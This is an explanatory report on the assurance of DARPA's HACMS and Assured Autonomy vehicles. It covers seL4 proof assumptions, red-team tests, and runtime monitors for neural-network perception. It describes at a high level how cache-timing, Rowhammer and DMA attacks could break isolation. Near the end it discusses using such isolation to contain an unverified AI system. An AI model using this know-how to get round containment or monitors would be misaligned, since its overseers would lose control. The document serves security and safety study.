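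The strength of DARPA's second statement depends on how many people have tried to attack the vehicles. Anyone can study the quadcopter's code, but only Boeing's engineers and the red team had access to the Little Bird, so its clean record reflects attempts by very few people.

The red team's conclusion is more careful than either statement. "Most forms of attack" allows for exceptions such as radio jamming. The sentence about memory, arithmetic and isolation covers only the formally verified components, not the handwritten drivers, the Linux systems or VxWorks, and it reports only what the red team identified in the time it had. Raymond Richards, the DARPA program manager, told Air Force Magazine that testing becomes less effective as software grows more complex, which also applies to red-team testing.

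### Security and safe flight

The red team tried to take control of the vehicles or disrupt them, so an autopilot that loses control in a strong gust, without any attack, could have passed every trial. Evidence about such failures comes from the flight tests, where the helicopter behaved as it had before. Those flights took place over a few days in July 2015 and about two weeks in early 2017, with a pilot ready to take over. They could reveal a serious loss of function, but not a rare failure. Even 100 hours without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 per 100 hours.

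The clearest overlap between security and safety is the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. The flight computer uses weaker corrections on the ground than in the air, so a helicopter that wrongly concludes it has landed may be unable to stay stable. Boeing showed this in a simulation that assumed an attacker had already made the original algorithm give the wrong answer. The new version, generated with SPIRAL, correctly handled a simulated attack that caused an arithmetic error.

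Boeing did not repeat the test on the aircraft because it judged that demonstrating a compromised algorithm near the ground was too dangerous, even with a safety pilot on board. It left the new version out of the software that flew, so one of the few components on the helicopter with a proof of functional correctness was tested only in simulation.

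## The assumptions behind the HACMS guarantee

The air team's main claim, that the vehicle carries out only authenticated commands from its ground station, holds only under certain conditions. DARPA excluded some kinds of attack from the program. The air team used some software without a proof, and several steps in the chain of proof were still open when the program ended. Fisher and colleagues, Cofer and colleagues, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein and colleagues, each list some of these conditions.

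### Attacks that the program excluded

DARPA assumed that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, since remote attacks can reach many vehicles at once. In the simplified quadcopter design, the mission computer authenticates commands before they reach the CAN bus, so a person who wired a device to the bus could send the flight computer unauthenticated commands. Cars have the same weakness. According to Fisher and colleagues, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed in 2010 that anyone who plugged into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software on every computer connected to its networks.

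Physical and remote attacks are hard to separate. A year later, Kohno and Savage put a virus on a repair shop's computer, and it spread to the car when a mechanic connected the two. The 2017 Little Bird flight included the same kind of attack, through an infected USB device, so the air team had partly dropped the assumption by then, though it tested only one socket and one virus on that flight.

To limit the scope of the program, DARPA also assumed that the hardware was correct. If it isn't, the kernel proofs don't predict what the computer will do. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, lists radiation, overclocking and Rowhammer among the things that void the guarantee. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighboring cells. It needs only a program running on the machine, so an attacker who controlled the camera software could try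 it remotely. Arm and RISC-V, two families of processor design, now have formal descriptions of their instructions, which seL4's machine-code proofs use. However, Heiser notes that nobody guarantees that the chips match these descriptions.

The assumption of strong cryptography is that nobody can break the cipher or guess the key, and that the code implements the cipher correctly. If either part is false, forged commands pass the check. Nobody has proved the first part for any cipher in practical use, but researchers have made progress on the second. Fisher and colleagues list a verified implementation of a standard authentication algorithm, with 407 lines of code and 14,400 lines of proof. Chlipala's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* describes Fiat Cryptography, which generates arithmetic code for encryption along with proofs that the code is correct. Google's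 Chrome browser uses this code for most of its secure connections.

The air team trusted authorized users because it did not want to limit what a military operator may do. Cofer and colleagues concede that if an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The operator and the ground station therefore belong to the trusted computing base, although the proofs cover only the aircraft. The geofence reduces this exposure by making an exception to the trust in authorized commands. It rejects any route that crosses the boundary, even one from the real operator.

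The team excluded radio jamming because nobody can control who transmits. An attacker can also flood the receiver with well-formed messages, which take up its capacity even if they all fail authentication. Neither attack lets the attacker command the vehicle; they break only the guarantee that it will act on genuine commands. The team required the vehicle to follow a set procedure when the link failed, and in Phase 1 added a module that detects flooding. Jamming is the best handled of the five exclusions because the vehicle can detect when the assumption fails and respond.

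### Software trusted without proof

Most of Trusted Build had no proof. The tool generated code for VxWorks, eChronos, seL4 and Linux, so a full proof would probably have required a formal description of each. The CAmkES proofs start from the description that Trusted Build generated, so they would not have caught an error in the tool's translation of the AADL model. The main evidence that the tool made no such error on the two aircraft is that the finished software flew and withstood the red team's attacks.

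The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks because it had a PowerPC processor, which is not among those that Klein and colleagues list for seL4. The mission computer shielded the flight computer from attackers, but not from bugs in the flight computer's own software. Heiser cites critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, other commercial systems built on small kernels, so a small kernel is not enough for security without a proof.

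A version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less important tasks share a processor, is now closer to being suitable for flight computers. It limits how much processor time each task can use. For example, a network driver could have 2 microseconds in every 10, leaving 80% for the control loop and other tasks. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the verification company Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for this version on RISC-V in 2026 and will adapt it to 64-bit Arm.

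Klein and colleagues accepted ordinary C in the helicopter's network component because an attacker who controlled it could only tamper with packets, and encryption protects the commands. Their argument depends on the assumption about cryptography and on a less obvious one about devices.

Many devices, including most network cards, use direct memory access (DMA) to write incoming data to memory without going through the processor. The kernel confines programs by controlling the processor's memory hardware, which DMA bypasses, so a program that controls such a device might use it to overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proofs hold only if such devices are absent or behave properly, and that their drivers "can and must be formally verified for the proof to carry over".

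The network component had no such proof. If its device used DMA, the claim that a hijacked component could only tamper with packets depended on a further safeguard. Some computers have a second memory controller (an IOMMU or system MMU) that restricts devices' access to memory. Klein and colleagues recommend it for devices that a Linux guest controls directly. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* reports that none of the verified kernel versions takes this controller into account.

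The gap also affects the camera partition, whose Linux system communicated with several hardware devices. The red team's failure to escape from the partition is evidence that these devices were properly confined, but the kernel theorems do not prove that they were.

Verified drivers look more realistic on newer systems. An Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Heiser reports that early attempts to verify components of this size with automatic tools have been promising.

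### Unfinished links in the chain of proof

Three of these links connect the kernel's theorems to a claim about the vehicle. The fourth, timing channels, has a larger literature and is covered in its own section below.

The proof about the initializer covers a model, not the C code, so a coding error could give a component a capability that was not on the list. Klein and colleagues defend the proof by noting that it exceeds the requirements of the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. By May 2026, the seL4 Foundation listed system initialization as verified for only one configuration, on an ARMv7 board.

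The kernel's own boot code runs even earlier. It has about 1,200 lines, and the proofs assume that it leaves the kernel in a correct starting state.

The glue-code proofs covered only remote procedure calls. An error in the code for events or shared memory could corrupt data on its way between two correct components. In 2019, Heiser still described verification of the CAmkES glue code as in progress.

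The last step, from the kernel theorems to a security claim about the whole system, was still informal in 2018. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains one reason a complete proof has taken so long. To prove something about a program that runs on seL4, an engineer needs facts about each system call of the form "if this is true before the call, that is true after it". The seL4 reference manual implies such facts in English. The functional correctness proof shows that the C code matches the formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification has the behavior the manual describes.

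A call that waits for another program is especially difficult. Suppose a program asks for a signal and none has arrived. The process goes as follows:

1. The kernel suspends the program.
2. Other programs run and enter the kernel any number of times for unrelated reasons.
3. One of them sends the signal, and the kernel wakes the first program.

The waiting program makes a single call, but the proof has to combine all these entries into the kernel and show that the unrelated ones change nothing the program relies on. Sison says that no earlier operating system verification had done this for a call that waits on another program. His group had almost finished the proofs for a few cases. Researchers had already verified the main message loop of Microkit, a newer framework for seL4 systems with a fixed structure, but they had to assume these facts about the kernel. Nine years after HACMS ended,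 the connection between a verified kernel and a verified program was still partly assumed.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem covers what one partition can learn from the kernel's stored data, but not what it can learn from timing. An attacker can exploit timing through the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The attacker's program fills part of a cache with its own data, waits while the cryptography component runs, and then times its own memory accesses. A slow access means that the component used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. If the secret key affects which memory the component uses, many such measurements can reveal the key.

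Neither program reads the other's memory, so the integrity theorem still holds. But someone who has the key can forge commands that pass authentication. If the key leaks from the mission computer, an attacker could take control of the vehicle even though seL4 had prevented every forbidden change to memory.

Researchers knew about this gap before the HACMS vehicles flew. The seL4 group had published measurements of timing channels on its kernel in 2014. The gap drew public attention in January 2018, 11 months after the final helicopter flight, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors. Processors predict which instructions will come next and execute them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache. A Spectre attack causes a program to use secret data after a wrong prediction, and the attacker recovers the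 secret by timing cache accesses.

On his blog microkerneldude, Heiser argued in 2020 that speculation alone is harmless, because a Spectre attack needs a timing channel to get the information out. He blamed the instruction-set architecture, the contract between hardware and software, which deliberately omits timing. Chlipala similarly uses the two flaws as an example of a specification omitting something that later turns out to matter for security. A processor can execute every instruction as its manual describes and still leak a key, so the HACMS assumption of correct hardware was not enough to guarantee secrecy.

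The seL4 group's response is time protection, which prevents one program's activity from affecting another's timing. Qian Ge and colleagues proposed that every part of the processor that can carry traces of a program's activity must be either divided between programs or reset when the processor switches between them.

The kernel can divide large caches among programs by giving each program memory addresses that map to separate parts of the cache, a technique called cache coloring. This wastes some memory because the hardware fixes the size and number of the parts. The smallest caches and the processor's prediction tables cannot be divided this way, so the kernel must clear them at each switch between programs. It must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the length of the switch could otherwise reveal what the previous program had done.

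Ge found that padding the time in software worked, but that the x86 and Arm processors she tested lacked instructions for clearing some of the hidden state. A few of the channels were impossible to close. The group then worked with ETH Zürich on an open RISC-V processor, which now has an instruction that clears everything within the processor core and waits until a set time. Its large cache has adjustable partitions that the kernel can clear separately.

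The group is now trying to prove that time protection works on seL4. According to *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), the central property of the proof is that while the kernel serves one partition, it touches only memory addresses that the security policy assigns to that partition. The group plans to prove this for the specification and then carry the proof down to the C code, but the work was unfinished in June 2026. The proof also depends on the new RISC-V hardware, so it would not apply to the HACMS aircraft, which had Arm and Intel processors.

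### Bugs in the unproved parts

Experience with two verified programs suggests that bugs turn up in the unproved parts. John Regehr's group at the University of Utah built Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated programs. In 2011 the group reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and in its model of the hardware. CompCert's developers have since fixed and verified the front end.

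Regehr's group found no errors in the middle part of CompCert, which had a proof, after about six years of processor time, but found errors in that part of every other compiler it tested. This is a better comparison than the red-team trials provided, because Csmith tested the verified and unverified compilers in the same way. The result also matters for HACMS because Ivory generates C code, and a compiler other than CompCert could introduce an error into that code even if the source is memory-safe.

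seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports a similar pattern for seL4. In more than 15 years, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. Users and developers have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code, assumptions about the hardware and assumptions about the compiler. They have also found some in unverified versions of seL4, such as the one that uses Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. The helicopter's mission computer ran a Linux virtual machine on an Intel processor, so it belonged to a class of systems in which people later found bugs.

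The foundation promotes seL4, and its record counts only departures from the specification. Behavior that the specification allows but users do not expect is not a functional correctness defect. However, seL4's code and proofs are public, so outsiders can check them.

In 2026 the foundation released seL4 17.0.0 after auditing code that the proofs do not cover even in verified versions. The release fixed security problems, and the AI company Anthropic had reported a number of them. The foundation did not say in its announcement how serious the problems were or whether any would have let software escape its partition.

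### What the seL4 proofs cover in 2026

seL4 has many configurations, and each proof applies only to some of them. The presentation *seL4 verification* counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified in 2024. The table shows the main relevant configurations.

| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7, no virtual machines | Proved | Proved | Proved |
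| ARMv7 with virtual machines | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Proved | Proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, no virtual machines | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Intel, no virtual machines | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit Intel with virtual machines | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. The entries also depend on the exact board. The first row is for the Sabre Lite, an ARMv7 board, while another ARMv7 board in the foundation's list has only the proof that the C code matches the specification. All of these proofs are for a single processor core, and work on a multicore version is in progress.

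The quadcopter's mission computer ran a Linux virtual machine on an ARM Cortex-A15, an ARMv7 processor, so it corresponds to the second row. The integrity theorem is the main reason to expect hostile software in that virtual machine to stay there, but it still had not been proved for this version in May 2026. The quadcopter was therefore better covered by proofs than the Little Bird, which corresponds to the last row, but its isolation also rested partly on testing. A designer starting today could get both virtual machines and the isolation proofs by choosing a 64-bit Arm processor.

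### What engineers and users take from the proofs

The seL4 Foundation argues that "[a]ssumptions are not limitations or problems". With a complete list of assumptions, people must trust only a few small pieces of code, such as the roughly 340 lines of assembly in the ARM kernel, instead of thousands of lines. Klein and colleagues describe verification as a lens that focuses review, testing and debugging on critical code that has no proof. The experience with CompCert and the seL4 audit supports this, because testers and auditors found the bugs where the lists of assumptions pointed.

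The argument is strongest for the kernel, whose developers have kept a detailed list of its assumptions. Even there, the foundation says readers have to trust its team to have found all the conditions for the part of the proof about how the kernel accesses its own memory. For a whole vehicle, someone has to combine these assumptions with those of the drivers, the build tools, the cryptography and the ground station. An engineer who looked only at the HACMS threat model would not learn that a network card could undermine the isolation proof.

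Users may also think researchers proved more than they did. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not mean you have a verified kernel, building on a verified version does not mean your system enforces isolation, and "verified" does not mean there are no bugs. DARPA made the same mistake when it described the isolation on the helicopter as mathematically guaranteed. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, makes the broader point in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component can behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

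The defenders are right that explicit assumptions make engineers' work easier, but the people who decide whether to buy or fly a vehicle seldom read proof assumptions, and the word "verified" gives them no reason to ask which processor the proof covers. Heiser wrote in 2020 that people who misunderstand the conditions might overestimate the guarantees. He wanted the foundation to certify exactly which versions are verified and under what conditions, and eventually to let adopters rerun the proofs on the code they deploy. These measures would have exposed the gap in the helicopter's kernel before it flew, but not an error in Trusted Build or an unconfined network card.

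## Assured Autonomy: assurance when a component has learned its behavior

The HACMS teams could write down what each trusted component was supposed to do, even when they could not prove that it did. Engineers often cannot write such a specification for a neural network. Boeing's test aircraft in the Assured Autonomy program, which taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing, illustrates the problem. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the nose wheel is from the centerline and how far the aircraft's heading differs from the runway's. A conventional controller steers using these two numbers. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a network of about 100 layers with more than two million weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

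### The five premises with a neural network

1. *The contracts together imply the system claim.* This can still be true, but somebody has to write the network's contract. One candidate is that the estimate is within half a meter of the true offset whenever the camera sees the runway. A tool such as AGREE could use that guarantee. But "sees the runway" is as hard to define in terms of pixels as an obstacle is, and each picture consists of 216,000 numbers.
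2. *Each component meets its contract.* The code only multiplies and adds, so engineers could write it in Ivory and prove that it does the arithmetic correctly. The same proof would hold for a network with random weights. The behavior depends on the weights, which come from training data and not from a specification.
3. *The running system has only the interactions in the model.* Nothing changes here. seL4 can confine a neural network as well as it confined the camera's Linux system.
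4. *The built image matches the model.* This holds if the weights are fixed. But DARPA's definition of a learning-enabled component also covers software that keeps learning in service, and its weights may change after the engineers have tested it.
5. *The assumptions about the world hold.* Nobody can list every scene that the camera might encounter. The slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, show a network trained in clear and overcast weather that then meets a runway intersection with no centerline, an obscured centerline and shadows.

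Isolation can confine the network but cannot correct its output. If the network reports that the aircraft is on the centerline when it is three meters to the left, the error reaches the controller over a declared connection, as the false camera target did on the Little Bird.

In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) of SRI propose keeping the argument compositional by dividing an autonomous system into perception, which maintains an internal model of the world, and action, which uses that model. Engineers then have to show that the model is accurate and that the actions are safe if it is. The second claim resembles the contracts in HACMS, with the accuracy of the model as its assumption. To support the first claim, the system predicts what it should sense next. A large prediction error means either that a sensor or its interpretation is wrong or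 that the world has changed. The system masks the error in the first case and revises the model in the second. Perception remains the hardest part to assure, because the safety argument for action depends on the model's accuracy, which nobody can prove in advance.

### Conditional evidence

Continual assurance, DARPA's answer to these problems, requires a way to mark the evidence that the vehicle must keep checking. In slides for prospective bidders in August 2017, DARPA distinguished ordinary evidence from "conditional evidence", which supports a claim only while some condition holds. Suppose tests in clear weather show that the taxiing network's estimates are accurate. An engineer can enter this result in the assurance case on the condition that the camera's current pictures resemble those in the tests. A runtime monitor checks the condition during taxiing. If the condition fails, the claim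 loses its support, and a guard, software that enforces a safety limit, can stop the aircraft.

This replaces some of the assumptions in premise 5 with measurements, but the argument now depends on the monitor detecting when the condition fails.

The program's four technical areas divided this work:

- *Design for assurance:* groups built tools to verify and simulate learning-enabled systems, which produced evidence and the conditions attached to it.
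- *Monitoring and control:* groups wrote the software that checks those conditions and enforces safety limits.
- *Dynamic assurance:* groups combined the evidence into an assurance case that a computer could evaluate during operation.
- *Integration:* the owners of the vehicles supplied test problems and checked the results by experiment. DARPA barred them from also winning contracts to build the tools.

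The slides quote a RAND estimate that demonstrating safety by driving would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. DARPA therefore wanted tools that would reduce the number of physical trials. It gave these targets as illustrations:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
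| Extra computing for monitors | none to compare | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | none to compare | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The last target would leave 10 to 100 trials, too few to reveal a rare failure, so nearly all confidence that the vehicle is safe would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

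### The three vehicles after the first phase

According to DARPA's January 2020 summary of the three demonstrations, Boeing and its partners tested their tools in a flight simulator and on a small aircraft. Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit analyzed the design using formal models of the system and its uncertain environment. During the live exercise, the aircraft detected an obstacle on the runway and steered around it. When the testers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

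On land, HRL Laboratories calculated the conditions under which a neural network would behave unsafely and confirmed them in simulation. It then tested its tools on an Army off-road vehicle, a Polaris MRZR. A learned program sorted the points measured by a laser scanner into "ground" and "not ground" so the vehicle could recognize and drive around obstacles. DARPA reported that the program satisfied proven mathematical properties and clearly outperformed a baseline, but did not name the properties.

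Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle did its inspection without a map of the area. Vanderbilt University contributed ALC, a set of integrated tools for modeling a system's architecture, collecting data, and training and verifying its learned components. The vehicle did in one mission what usually takes several, using much less time and energy. DARPA gave no comparable measure of the gain in safety.

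The summary contains no counts of runs, missed obstacles or false alarms for any vehicle. Unlike the HACMS red-team trials, these demonstrations used test problems that the vehicle owners had set. The demonstrations are evidence that the tools could run on real vehicles and respond to some expected hazards.

### From the network's error to a claim about the aircraft

The Boeing partner SGT, whose researchers worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, published the most detailed example of assurance during operation. The work began with the network alone. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to predict the network's error on each picture and the uncertainty of that prediction. The model is based on the assumption that pictures with similar features produce similar errors, so its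 uncertainty grows for pictures unlike those it was trained on.

The group trained the network on simulated taxiing at noon in clear weather, and the error model on 600 pictures taken at noon in clear and overcast weather. On other pictures from the same conditions as those 600, 68% of the real errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. For a perfect model of this kind, the figures would be about 68% and 95%. The error model's uncertainty was noticeably higher in fog and at 6 p.m., which could serve as a warning that the network was outside familiar conditions. But it was also high for about the first 350 pictures of one run at noon in clear weather, where some of the real errors fell outside the predicted range. The group suspected that the 600 pictures did not cover these conditions well enough.

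An accurate network does not guarantee that the aircraft stays near the centerline, since the controller might, for example, overcorrect. The 2020 paper therefore calculates the probability of a claim about the whole aircraft, that the nose wheel is within 2 meters of the centerline. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities and repeated at each time step. This is not a neural network, and "position model" is a clearer name for it here. It works as follows:

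1. Divide the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of which lie within 2 meters of the centerline.
2. Take the probability of each interval at the previous step, along with the neural network's estimates at that step. Because the controller steered by those estimates, they help to predict where the aircraft is now.
3. Adjust the probabilities using the current picture. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on pictures taken at known positions, gives a probability for each interval. If a monitor flags the picture as unusual, the model relies on it less.
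4. Add up the probabilities of the seven inner intervals.

In one test the total was about 95%. The model can also repeat step 2 without new pictures to forecast about the next two seconds. The group chose this period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2-meter limit.

The claim counts as false when the model's estimated probability that the aircraft is outside the limit is at least 30%. The group and its industrial partners chose 30% by judgment, to avoid both running off the runway and stopping too often. The software converts the result into a command to stop, slow down or continue.

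The group tested the position model in simulated conditions absent from the data used to develop either it or the neural network. An "excursion" here means the aircraft was actually more than 2 meters from the centerline.

| Neural network's training | Test conditions | Excursions that the network's own estimate revealed | Excursions that the position model caught | Safe positions that the model accepted |
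|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 98% |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 80% |

The last row shows why a system cannot rely on the network to detect its own failures. Under an overcast sky, the network detected almost none of the times the aircraft was too far from the centerline. The position model detected nearly all of them, though it also rejected one safe position in five.

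These results come from simulations of the aircraft taxiing at constant speed, and Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that the validation is not exhaustive. The position model also learned from pictures, about 37,000 of them, from the same kinds of conditions as the network's training set. Premise 2 therefore applies to it too, and the model and the network might both fail in the same unfamiliar scene. The group replies that the model is simple enough to inspect and perhaps to verify formally. That is plausible for the links between its variables, but less so for its 280 decision trees, which take pictures as input.

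The threshold also has a weakness. Used alone, it would let the aircraft continue even when the model's output gives no information about the aircraft's position. The group designed the model to fall back on equal probabilities when its inputs are unlike its data. With nine equally likely intervals, the two outside the limit have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% threshold.

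### Passing confidence up the argument

The probability that the aircraft is near the centerline supports only one claim in an assurance case. To evaluate the rest, Denney and colleagues attach conditions to the evidence at the bottom of the argument. One condition might be that a signal has arrived at each of the last three time steps. The software colors each item green for high confidence, orange for uncertain or red for very low confidence, and passes the colors upward:

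- A claim is green only if all its subclaims are green.
- It is orange if none is red but at least one is orange.
- Under a strict rule, it is red if any subclaim is red. Under a permissive rule, it is red only if some subclaims are red and none is green.

Suppose safe taxiing depends on the aircraft's position, the camera and the brakes, and the evidence for the brakes turns red while the other two stay green. The strict rule makes the main claim red. The permissive rule doesn't, even though an aircraft without brakes is unsafe. The permissive rule makes more sense when the subclaims are alternatives, such as two independent ways of stopping.

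The colors mean something only if the subclaims imply the claim above them. If the case omits a subclaim about obstacles, the main claim can be green while a truck stands on the runway. This is premise 1 again, and it is one reason *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that every step in an assurance case should be deductive, even if this requires more evidence.

Denney and colleagues update the assurance case during missions for the computer to use and between missions for people to use. The updates between missions include revising the probabilities of dangerous events. If an event occurred m times in N earlier runs, its estimated probability is m/N, and engineers expect about k·m/N occurrences in the next k missions. If they see more, they add the new occurrences and missions to the old totals. For instance, 10 events in 1,000 runs give a probability of 1%, so 2 events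 are acceptable in the next 200 missions. If 5 occur, the new estimate is 15/1,200, or 1.25%. If the resulting risk of an accident exceeds the system's target, operators stop using the system.

The formula gives a simulated run the same weight as a real mission. After one event in a million simulated runs, a second event during the first 1,000 real flights raises the estimate only to about two in a million. The real flights alone would give an estimate nearer one in a thousand, so a serious problem could go unnoticed for years if the simulator is inaccurate.

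### ReSonAte: the risk of a collision, moment by moment

Vanderbilt's group calculated risk during operation. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts with a bow-tie diagram, a standard safety engineering tool that shows how a threat leads to an accident and which barriers can prevent it. In their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier is a learned controller, and the second is automatic emergency braking.

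ReSonAte estimates risk by multiplying the rate of a threat by the probability that each barrier fails in the current conditions. In an example with invented numbers, a car meets one obstacle a minute, its controller handles 90% of them, and its emergency brake handles 95% of the rest, so the collision rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per minute. If a blurred camera and heavy rain reduce those percentages to 50% and 80%, the rate becomes 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per minute, twenty times as high. When the risk exceeds a set limit, the software marks the corresponding goal in the assurance case as invalid, and the car stops.

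The group estimated the probabilities from simulations in which only one threat could occur. According to *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), the software stores these probabilities in tables and looks them up while the vehicle is moving. In 608 further simulations, collisions were more frequent where ReSonAte had estimated a higher risk, although it overestimated the risk when its estimate was above one collision per minute. Its changing estimates fit the data better than a constant rate did, even though the group had calculated the constant rate from the same collisions.

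The simulated car crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, which gave the group plenty of collisions to check its estimates against. A vehicle fit for the road would crash too rarely for this. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest steering the simulations toward rare, dangerous combinations. The multiplication also requires that the barriers have no failures in common, but the same computer runs both the controller and the emergency brake, so its failure would disable both.

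The monitors also slowed the system. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs increased the time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car would travel about 3 meters per cycle instead of 30 centimeters. This was a research prototype running on a desktop computer, but its overhead was far above DARPA's goal of 10%.

In a preliminary test with a simulated undersea vehicle, ReSonAte's estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25% when a thruster lost power and fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters.

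### Continuous assurance since the program

Later work has tried to connect these updates to the rest of a system's life cycle. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA Ames propose linking the assurance case to the software operators already use to monitor a remote vehicle.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Michael Fisher and colleagues, 2025) also covers changes that engineers make after deployment. Its framework sets a minimum confidence for a claim, for example 95%, and the software reopens the claim for review if confidence falls below that level. When somebody updates the system, engineers sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use each claim's recorded cost estimate to decide which evidence to renew first.

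The group has built only the design-time part, using a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site as its example. Its tool automatically rewrites part of the assurance case when the results of a probabilistic model checker change, but engineers still have to link the other model checker's results by hand. The group has only proposed running the monitors and renewing evidence after an update, so in 2025 it was still planning a link between design and operation that DARPA had asked for in 2017.

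The idea of dynamic assurance cases has also spread beyond vehicles. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites both the 2020 article in which the NASA Ames group set out the idea and a paper on dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

### HACMS as a precedent for guarantees about AI

HACMS looks like a natural precedent for the provable safety guarantees that some researchers want for AI systems. Fisher called the program a proof of concept for formal methods at scale, and DARPA (2025) wrote that its tools generated machine-checkable proofs that "the code was safe and secure". Fisher claimed that systems built with formal methods could be much more secure than usual, but she made no claim about learned behavior.

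In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that promised guarantees deserve skepticism because today's technologies don't come with them. Drones, for example, have no proof that they cannot crash. If such proofs were practical, he argues, their commercial value would already have led to well-known examples. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of one proposal for such guarantees, counts his essay among the two most substantial critiques. An advocate of provably safe AI replied to Dickson that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of their difficulty. But he expects that within a decade adversaries will be much stronger, which would increase the need for proofs, and AI systems will be more mathematically sophisticated.

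HACMS addresses Dickson's argument only in part, and his point about drones still holds. The team proved that the quadcopter dropped unauthenticated messages, but not that it couldn't crash. The closest result in the program was Carnegie Mellon's collision-avoidance theorem for a ground robot, which assumes accurate sensors and a known braking rate.

HACMS does support a narrower claim, that engineers can limit what untrusted software can reach. Such limits could help contain an AI system whose code and weights nobody has verified, if the harm would come through a connection the system doesn't need. They don't help when the harm comes through the system's ordinary output, as with the taxiing network's estimates. Assured Autonomy is the closer precedent for that problem. Its teams mostly offered probabilities estimated from simulation, though some also proved properties of vehicles steered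 by neural networks, using simplified models of what the camera sees.

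## Proofs about vehicles steered by neural networks

Suppose a vehicle is meant to follow a straight line but is e meters to the right of it. At each step it estimates its offset as e + d, where d is its perception error, and corrects by a fifth of the estimate. Its new offset is e − 0.2(e + d), or 0.8e − 0.2d. If neither e nor d exceeds 1 meter in size, the new offset is at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 meter in size. By induction, a vehicle that starts within 1 meter of the line stays within 1 meter of it, provided that d never exceeds 1 meter in size.

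This proof covers the whole closed loop but needs only one fact about perception, the bound on d. If the bound fails even once, the conclusion can fail too. With an error of −5 meters at e = 1, the vehicle estimates that it is 4 meters left of the line, so it steers right and ends at 1.8 meters, outside the proved band.

Neural networks make both parts of this proof harder. If a network chooses the correction, no simple formula gives the next offset, so a tool has to calculate where the vehicle could go. If a network estimates the offset from camera images, somebody has to justify the bound on d. Researchers have made much more progress on the calculation than on the bound.

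### Calculating every reachable state

For a network that reads a few numbers, such as position and speed, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of starting states, for example every position within 10 centimeters of the line.
2. Calculate every command that the network could give for a state in the set.
3. Calculate every state that the vehicle could reach by following one of those commands until the network's next decision.
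4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new set.

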